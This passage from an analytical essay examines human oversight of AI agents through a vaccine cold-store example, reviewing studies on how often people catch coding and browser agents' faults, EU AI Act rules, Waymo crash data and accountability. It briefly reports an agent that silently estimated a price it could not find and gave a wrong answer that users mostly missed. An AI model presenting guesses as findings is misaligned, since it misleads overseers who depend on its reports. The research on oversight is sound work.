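| Step reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
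| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults by other means, such as reading the code directly. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of charges, but it ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The cold store manager has the same problem. If the manager asks the agent whether the worker discarded tray 14, the agent will say yes, but a photograph of the label might show otherwise.

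Participants' confidence was nearly useless for telling whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on the hidden faults they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowledge of the work matters more for oversight than knowledge of the agent.

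After participants saw how they had done on the first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that. Failures may also keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. If the pattern holds up, a single success from an agent that usually works will be enough to make its overseer less alert again.

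The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the stakes were low, so the 39% isn't a general rate. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so we also can't tell how many faults the participants would have introduced themselves.

One possible remedy is a better display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several displays for an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people used the existing display, which lists every step the agent takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

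The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect their difficulty. But participants' explanations support the idea that the design mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows that process.

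In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers they rejected with the old interface. People did find errors faster with the new interface (230 seconds on average, down from 271). But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6), though the size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 such cases with each interface. Although staff caught no more errors with the new interface, a manager who tested it by asking them how sure they felt would have concluded that it worked much better.

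These experiments last about an hour, but people who oversee AI systems do it as a job. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors disliked the repetition and never knew whether their corrections changed anything. Their lecturer used the feedback only once to update the assistant. The tutors found the work more interesting when a filter let them choose which conversations to read, and they liked sharing cases with each other, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught, but it suggests that overseers also need feedback, and that they may stop making corrections if the company ignores them.

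### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that four conditions are necessary and sufficient for an overseer to be effective. The right-hand column shows how the cold store's manager could fail to meet each one.

| Condition | What it requires | How the manager could lack it |
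|---|---|---|
| Causal power | He can do something that changes the outcome | He can reverse a discard in the log, but the vials are already in the waste container |
| Epistemic access (access to the facts) | He knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it | He sees only what the worker typed |
| Self-control | He can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping his attention on the job | He reads sixty normal entries after a full day's work |
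| Fitting intentions | He wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | His bonus depends on low waste, so he hesitates to discard doubtful stock |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who lacks them can't fairly carry the responsibility, even if his contract assigns it to him. Some evidence suggests that people feel this themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone's crash.

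The conditions are more useful for finding what is missing than for certifying that oversight works. "Enough" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, so we often learn that overseers lacked it only when they miss something. The programmers who overlooked hidden faults could read, test and change all the code, and seemed willing to do so, so in principle they had access to every fact they needed.

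The list does show that one remedy can't replace another. A stop button gives the manager causal power but no information about tray 14, and training improves his judgement but won't keep him awake. In the cold store, the company could meet the first condition by making the worker set trays aside for a day before she destroys them, and the second with thermometers that report directly. It could meet the third by having software pick out a few unusual entries, plus some at random, instead of sending him the whole log. It should also stop paying him for low waste. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

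The manager's ability to switch off the agent is useful only if the worker then has her own instructions and the authority to follow them. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops, but if the manager stops the agent during a refrigerator failure, the vaccines keep warming and nobody tells the worker where to move them.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

The harshest criticism of oversight rules concerns what they let organisations do. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions a machine makes alone, some require that a person be able to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

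Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. Officials follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which led to more people in detention. The second objection, which follows from the first, is that if everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifts blame from the people who bought the system to the people who operate it.

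A rough calculation shows when the second objection holds. Suppose overseers catch 39% of an agent's faults, as the programmers did with the hidden ones. If a company deploys an agent with about 65% more faults than it would otherwise have accepted, because it expects oversight to catch them, then about as many faults get through as if it had been more cautious and had no overseer. If the increase is larger, the public would have been safer with the more cautious company and no overseer.

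Green's evidence comes mostly from people who judge predictions about other people, such as whether a defendant will offend again, and Green acknowledges a study in which child-welfare staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. The first objection therefore seems overstated as a general claim about human ability. It is much better supported as a claim that the burden of proof lies with those who require oversight, since few of the policies Green examined cite evidence that the oversight they require works.

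Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, a government agency has to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans is effective. It should rule out some uses, such as those that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, it should consider how far the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a trustworthy algorithm can follow fixed rules, it can do most of the decision-making. People should decide alone when the decision needs discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. Second, the agency has to publish its justification and win approval through a public review before it uses the algorithm.

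Much of the first stage would suit a private cold store. The agent can send out the stock that expires soonest because that needs little discretion, but deciding whether a clinic with no other supply should receive doubtful vaccine needs a good deal. Before relying on the manager, the company could put 50 known faults into copies of old logs and count how many he finds. If he finds 20, it should plan for him to miss 60% of faults and fix the agent accordingly. A public vote on a private company's software is less realistic, though the clinics that receive the vaccine could reasonably ask to see the test result.

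### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment and for managing workers. Under Article 14, the provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to

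- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues show that together these duties cover an overseer's causal power and much of their access to the facts, but barely address their intentions. The level of detail is also uneven. The Act mentions a stop button but doesn't specify how well an overseer must understand the system. Automation bias is the only psychological problem it lists, although tiredness can impair oversight just as badly.

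Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider can therefore cite a stop button and a training course as evidence of oversight, while Green would ask for evidence that the oversight works. Technical standards may make the duties more precise, but Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

The duties don't apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

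Mona, the agent that interviewed and chose baristas in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk. An agent that only kept track of vaccines might not, but it probably would if it also measured each worker's hit rate and used it to assign inspections, because the Act's list includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. The company would then have to provide for oversight because of the agent's effect on workers, and perhaps not because of the vaccines.

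Even then, the manager's main difficulty would remain. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list covers the system's output but not its input. In the cold store, the input is whatever the worker types.

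## The argument for human-in-the-loop design, premise by premise

People use "human-in-the-loop design" to defend two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that owners should keep a person in the loop, so the cold store should have a worker even if a machine could do her job. The second is that designers should plan around the limits of any people already in the loop. For example, the agent shouldn't record the worker's replies as facts or wait all night for an answer. An owner could redesign the agent this way today and still plan to replace the worker next year.

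Five premises usually turn up in the argument, and the two conclusions don't depend on the same ones.

| Premise | Does keeping a person depend on it? | Does designing around people's limits depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't yet do much physical work at acceptable cost | It is nearly enough by itself, while it stays true | No, though it explains why people are there |
| People supply information and repairs that the AI lacks | It is one possible reason, once a machine could do the job | No, though it affects which design is best |
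| People's errors can be bounded at acceptable cost | Yes | Yes |
| People catch enough of the AI's mistakes | Only if the person is there as a check | No |
| Someone must be answerable | Only if that someone has to be in the loop | No |

If no affordable machine can move trays, the owner has to employ someone or close the store. Once such a machine exists, anyone who wants to keep the worker has to show that she adds something the machine wouldn't. The case for designing around her limits is much easier to make. It holds even if she is no better than a machine at anything, as long as she works there, her errors do harm, and some affordable change would reduce the harm.

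### Robots and the price of small jobs

Whether a robot costs too much depends on how much work there is for it. Many hospital pharmacies already have machines that store boxes of medicine and fetch them on request, but these machines move large numbers of standard boxes inside cabinets built for the purpose. The cold store has only a few hundred trays, kept in ordinary refrigerators, and an occasional leak to deal with.

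Suppose a robot arm able to do the job would cost $30,000 a year including repairs, and the worker costs $25 an hour. The arm would pay for itself only if it replaced about 3.3 hours of her work every day. If the agent needs her for two hours a day, those hours cost about $18,000 a year, and she can spend the rest of her shift unloading deliveries. If the arm's price halved, it would become the cheaper choice, even with no change in how well either of them moves trays.

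For the cold store in 2026, the premise is mainly a claim about prices and scale, and it could suddenly stop being true. To refute it, the owner would need to know how many hours a robot runs before someone has to intervene, not just see a video of it doing the task, because a robot that relies on a remote operator still has a person in its loop.

### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars offer a better-measured test because they already operate without a human driver. The largest independent comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to the police,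 compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

IIHS did the analysis, but the companies wrote the crash reports and Waymo supplied its own mileage, which no national rule requires it to publish. Companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. The result depends heavily on those judgements, because counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

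Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the omitted incidents. As a rough check, we can add that share of Waymo's omitted incidents back in, which raises its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crash less often, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

A company's written account of a crash can also make its car look better than it should. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify these accounts and compared the results with the separate coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. Driverless vehicles still compared well with human drivers when Jang used the coded fields instead. In the more serious rear-end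 crashes, they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

The injury figures need more caution. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in how often crashes cause injury. Waymo's crashes also happened mostly on slower streets. The human drivers included drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison is right for predicting what happens when Waymo replaces average drivers, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive driver.

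Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because they don't rely on the company's description of the crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. However, Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo itself was behind much of the earlier favourable research.

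Trends are harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless incidents in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But the government raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so some of the fall may come from incidents that no longer had to be reported. The estimate also relies on extrapolated mileage.

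This is strong evidence against a general rule that physical work needs a person on the spot. If Waymo's advantage is real, putting an average driver back in control would probably cause more crashes. But the evidence covers only one successful company. Cruise, a rival, stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the study gives no rate for Cruise because the company didn't publish comparable mileage. Waymo also still has remote staff who advise its cars on request. And it can spread the cost of its software over thousands of cars, while the owner of a single cold store has to justify the cost of a robot by the work it does there.

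### What people add

The baristas at Andon Café knew that eggs would probably explode in a high-speed oven, but the AI agent managing them lacked this knowledge. People often supply such knowledge, but whether that justifies keeping them depends on why the AI lacks it. The cold-store agent has no temperature reading because nobody has connected a thermometer to it, which is a reason to buy a thermometer rather than to keep a worker. The worker is harder to replace when she notices something nobody thought to measure, such as a puddle under the compressor, or when she finds a third refrigerator because the second has no power.

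Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a way to tell whether a person's answers can affect the result. In the theory of computation, a program may consult an outside source called an oracle, and they treat the person as the oracle. A question to the person is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. If the agent will discard tray 14 whatever the person replies, it hasn't made a real query. They distinguish three arrangements.

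- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the machine but can't otherwise change what it does. The worker watches the agent's plan and may halt it.
- In endpoint action, the machine does its work and the person makes one decision at the end. The agent offers three ways to rearrange a full refrigerator, and she picks one.
- In involved interaction, the person answers several real queries, and the machine uses each answer before it asks the next. The agent asks which shelves are free, then which trays will fit, then whether she can reach them.

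Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety. It can solve more problems with the same person, and every question reveals a little of what the machine is doing. It also suits people better than a long menu, because nobody could read a list of a million plans, but twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one plan from about that many.

The argument shows what a loop could do with a given set of answers, but not how good a person's answers will be. A worker may be replying without looking by the twentieth question, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that frequent interaction can hide shallow engagement. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The agent should therefore ask the worker about things she can see and it can't, and leave her out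 of decisions where she has nothing to add.

### Whether the errors can be bounded

Both conclusions depend on whether people's errors can be kept within tolerable limits without spending too much. We can calculate the errors in full for the cold store, using illustrative numbers as before. Of 10,000 trays, 200 are damaged, and the worker has a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The agent orders her to discard every tray she reports. Discarding a tray takes ten steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and three of the steps consist of identifying something. If she makes an error at one of those three, she discards a sound tray and leaves the reported one on the shelf.

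The owner adds three remedies, one after another.

- A colleague inspects the riskiest 1,000 trays again. They contain 80% of the damaged ones. Because he works in the same light, he misses 27% of the damaged trays that the worker missed (THERP's moderate dependence) instead of 15%.
- Whoever reports a tray photographs it before anyone discards it. From the pictures, the agent clears 80% of the sound trays, but it also wrongly clears 2% of the damaged ones.
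- The worker scans each tray's barcode at the bin, which removes 95% of identification errors.

Inspecting a tray takes 30 seconds, a photograph one minute, a discard three minutes and a scan ten seconds.

| | Before | With second inspection | With photographs too | With scanning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trays reported as damaged | 294 | 318 | 318 | 318 |
| Damaged trays left in stock | 35 | 18 | 22 | 17 |
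| Sound trays destroyed | 299 | 324 | 69 | 64 |
| Hours of work | 107 | 117 | 112 | 113 |

Before any remedies, 35 damaged trays remain in stock. The worker missed 30 of them, and she reported the other 5 correctly but then confused them with neighbouring trays. With all three remedies, the number of damaged trays left in stock falls by about half, the number of sound trays destroyed falls by almost four-fifths, and the work increases by 6%.

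The second inspection finds damaged trays but adds 24 false alarms. Photographs prevent about 255 sound trays from being discarded but return about four damaged ones to stock. They also save time overall, because people no longer spend three minutes discarding each of those sound trays. With fewer trays to discard, people have fewer chances to leave a refrigerator door open. Scanning does not prevent doors from being left open.

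Without the second inspection, photographs and scanning would take 103 hours in total, less than the original procedure, but would leave 34 damaged trays in stock. The second inspection therefore adds about 10 hours and removes 17 damaged trays, or roughly 36 minutes of work for each, which seems worthwhile for vaccines.

The weakest assumption is that the colleague will see what the worker missed. With high dependence between their inspections, 24 damaged trays would remain instead of 17. If he missed everything that she missed, 34 would remain, and his inspection would only have added false alarms. An owner who wants to claim that the errors are bounded has to test this assumption, for example by planting damaged trays and checking whether both miss the same ones.

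None of the three remedies requires the worker to be more careful. That fits the list of failures that Chiodo and colleagues compiled from earlier research and their own consultations with start-ups. Only one of the list's five categories covers failures of the person. The others cover the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace rules.

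### Whether people catch enough of the AI's mistakes

How many mistakes the worker must catch depends on how many the store's owner can tolerate. Suppose 5% of the agent's instructions are faulty and the owner can tolerate 1%. The worker would have to stop four out of five faulty instructions. If she did only as well as the programmers who fixed 39% of a coding agent's hidden faults, about 3% of instructions would still be faulty when she carried them out.

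She will catch some faults much more easily than others. She will almost certainly notice that the second refrigerator has no power, but she cannot know that the agent has misjudged which clinic needs a vaccine most. She may also recognise a bad plan without having a better one. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a published set of design patterns for human-in-the-loop systems includes no option for the person to simply abort a task. She has to correct it instead, which requires her to be as capable as the machine.

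A person whose only power is to stop the machine also has trouble staying alert, as overseers usually do, and she may lack the courage to interrupt it. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's digest similarly argues that a law can't make someone intervene at the rare moment when a system fails, because that is when she is least engaged.

Testing whether the worker catches errors would be more useful than assuming it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while assessors record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs correctly. The paper contrasts this with checklists, which are easier to apply but may not reduce the risks. In the cold store, someone could insert 30 harmless but faulty instructions into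 a month's work. If the worker stopped 12 of them, her measured catch rate would be 40%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. That would be enough to rule out the 80% she needs, but not to distinguish 40% from 50%.

If she fails the test, the owner learns that she isn't a sufficient safety check. He still needs someone to carry the trays and still has to design the agent's instructions around what she can and can't notice.

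### Whether someone in the loop has to be answerable

*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the usual argument for accountability. If an autonomous system causes harm, people want somebody to bear the consequences, and that person then has an incentive to prevent mistakes. But the incentive helps only if the person can prevent them. The worker can read labels more carefully if she knows she will answer for errors, but she can't repair an agent that has forgotten its own rules.

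*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people may attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the arrangement protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

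The Tempe crash is the standard example. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the safety operator, although investigators had found serious faults in Uber's software and safety culture. They overstate this slightly, because Uber reached a private settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family. They also mention a security-scanning system at a sports stadium that let two firearms through. The official explanation was "human error", but they blame how the system had been fitted into the work.

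A less dramatic version of this problem occurs in ordinary offices. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that the authority has moved to the AI but the worker still has to answer for the result. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is. The cold-store worker would face the same problem if a clinic phoned her to ask why its delivery hadn't come.

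Lawmakers can create such jobs without meaning to. They worry about something an algorithm does badly, so they insert a person who does it well and expect to get the strengths of both. But a person and a machine together have problems that neither has alone. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after a nickname for the Fitts list, "men are better at, machines are better at".

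Suppose a regulator decides that AI agents can't judge damage, and so requires the worker to confirm every discard. The agent then sends her messages such as "Tray 12 is damaged, confirm?" and she often agrees because the agent seems sure. The regulator wanted to combine her eyesight with the agent's consistency, but may get the agent's guess recorded as her judgment.

Crootof and colleagues are open to having people in the loop, but they want lawmakers to say what the person is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, accepting responsibility and slowing things down. They also want the law to regulate the whole system, as it does with railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. In the cold store, that would mean rules about the labels, the wording of questions and the time allowed, as well as whether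 a worker confirms.

The best reply to the accountability premise is that responsibility should follow actual control, which Sterz and colleagues' list breaks into power, knowledge and self-control. If the agent orders the worker to put vaccines in the freezer and she has no reason to know that freezing ruins them, she lacks the knowledge. The owner chose the agent, wrote her training and decided that nobody would check irreversible orders, so most of the responsibility is his, and some may belong to the agent's developer. If she knew that freezing would ruin the vaccines and didn't bother to object, much of the responsibility is hers.

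Control can be hard to trace, however. According to Chiodo and colleagues, when a person and a machine exchange questions and answers more often, it becomes easier to see what went into a decision but harder to say whose contribution caused the harm. They suggest borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had exposed the same worker, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

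That solution has two difficulties. Shares of control over a decision can't be counted the way years of exposure can, and Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, allowing a victim to recover the full amount from any one of the negligent employers. That harsher rule may be the better model for AI systems. Under it, the clinic could claim its whole loss from the owner, who could then argue with the developer about how to divide it.

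Someone should be answerable, but that person doesn't have to be in the loop. Waymo, for example, can be sued even though nobody sits at the wheel of its cars.

### What it costs the workers

The remedies that make the worker more reliable also let her employer watch her. Photographs show where she was and when. Scans record how long each tray takes, and planted trays measure her hit rate. An agent that knows her error rates can interpret her reports better, but her employer can use the same figures to discipline her.

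The three remedies also increase the work at the cold store from 107 hours to 113. If the owner doesn't pay for the extra hours, the worker and her colleague have to work about 6% faster, which is likely to bring back some of the errors that the remedies removed. An agent can increase the pace without anyone deciding that it should, if its designers set it to send each task as soon as the last one is done.

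Blame tends to fall on whoever left the clearest record. The log may show exactly who scanned tray 41 but not why the agent's message was ambiguous. The owner could make this fairer by keeping the agent's instructions and the information behind them for as long as he keeps the worker's scans, and by letting her see both. Lee and colleagues conclude that people whose work an AI directs need ways to inspect, contest and discuss its patterns over time. A worker might notice, for example, that the agent always sends the heaviest jobs at the end of her shift.

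The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, begins to address some of these problems. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery companies that use software to assign and monitor work. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must explain important automated decisions and review them on request. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. The directive also protects the people who oversee these systems from punishment for overriding them, which should help those who are afraid to intervene.

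It wouldn't cover the cold-store worker, who has an ordinary employer. It might cover a site where AI agents hire strangers for errands, if the site organises the work instead of just listing it.

California's 2026 limit on AI-only dismissals addresses a narrower problem. The dismissal at Andon Market probably wouldn't count as AI-only, because people at Andon Labs raised the question, challenged the agent's first answer and carried out the decision. Such a limit may therefore demand little, since an employer might satisfy it by having a manager approve every dismissal the software recommends.

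European data protection law generally prohibits software from making decisions on its own that seriously affect a person. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. A person formally made the final choice, but the court looked at how heavily lenders relied on the score and treated the scoring itself as the automated decision. Courts that take the same approach to dismissals could examine how often the manager has rejected the software's recommendation.

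### The worker and the robot arm

If the owner replaced the worker with a camera and a robot arm that cost the same as she does and had exactly her hit rate, false-alarm rate, slips and delays, the calculation above would give the same result. Would the store have lost anything?

A system that replaces the worker with a camera and an arm loses whatever the numbers didn't measure. The camera doesn't report the puddle, and the arm puts the vaccines into the refrigerator with no power. In the earlier illustration, where 5% of instructions were faulty, a worker who asked before departing from them prevented 40 bad outcomes in every 1,000 instructions. An arm that follows every instruction literally prevents none. This is a good reason to keep the worker, but it weakens as the agent improves. If only 0.5% of instructions were faulty, she would prevent 4 bad outcomes per 1,000.

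The store would also be more fragile without the worker. A power cut could stop the agent, the camera and the arm together, while a worker could still fill a cool box with ice. If the company ran a hundred stores, they would also share the same software weaknesses. Software that can't detect hairline cracks would miss them in every store on the same day, whereas a worker who can't see them affects only one store. The company's worst day would therefore be much worse, even if its average error rate were the same.

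There would be gains too. Nobody would have to carry trays in the cold, put up with constant monitoring or take the blame for the agent's orders. With no operator to blame, the owner would find it harder to deny responsibility.

Suppose the arm is improved further, so that it detects puddles, flags bad instructions as often as the worker did, has its own battery, and runs different software in every store. There is then no safety reason to keep the worker, and the only remaining reason is what the job means to her.

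Many people think a worker's enjoyment should count when tasks are assigned. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to act as managers and assign tasks to either an AI or a human worker. Participants were told how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the task compared with other work, on a scale up to 100. In the first experiment, it took about 35 points of enjoyment to make up for a 10-point advantage in accuracy. In a second experiment, it took about 61 when the stakes were described as high. In the first experiment and in the higher-stakes tasks of the second, participants also gave more weight to sparing the worker a task she disliked than to giving her one she liked.

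If the worker and the arm are equally accurate, the choice should depend on whether the worker enjoys the job, and someone who dislikes cold rooms would lose the job to the arm. But these experiments rest on the assumption that the worker had something else to do. The cold-store worker may have no other job, so she could lose her income, which the experiments didn't measure.

Protecting the dignity of the people affected, one of the roles on Crootof and colleagues' list, matters more in some loops than in others. It is a strong reason to involve a person when an AI recommends a dismissal, because the employee deserves to hear the decision from someone who can understand what it means to her. It is not a reason to have a person inspect trays of vaccine. The owner may still keep the worker who inspects the trays because she needs the job, and that can be a good reason, but he shouldn't tell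 the clinics that he is doing it for their safety.
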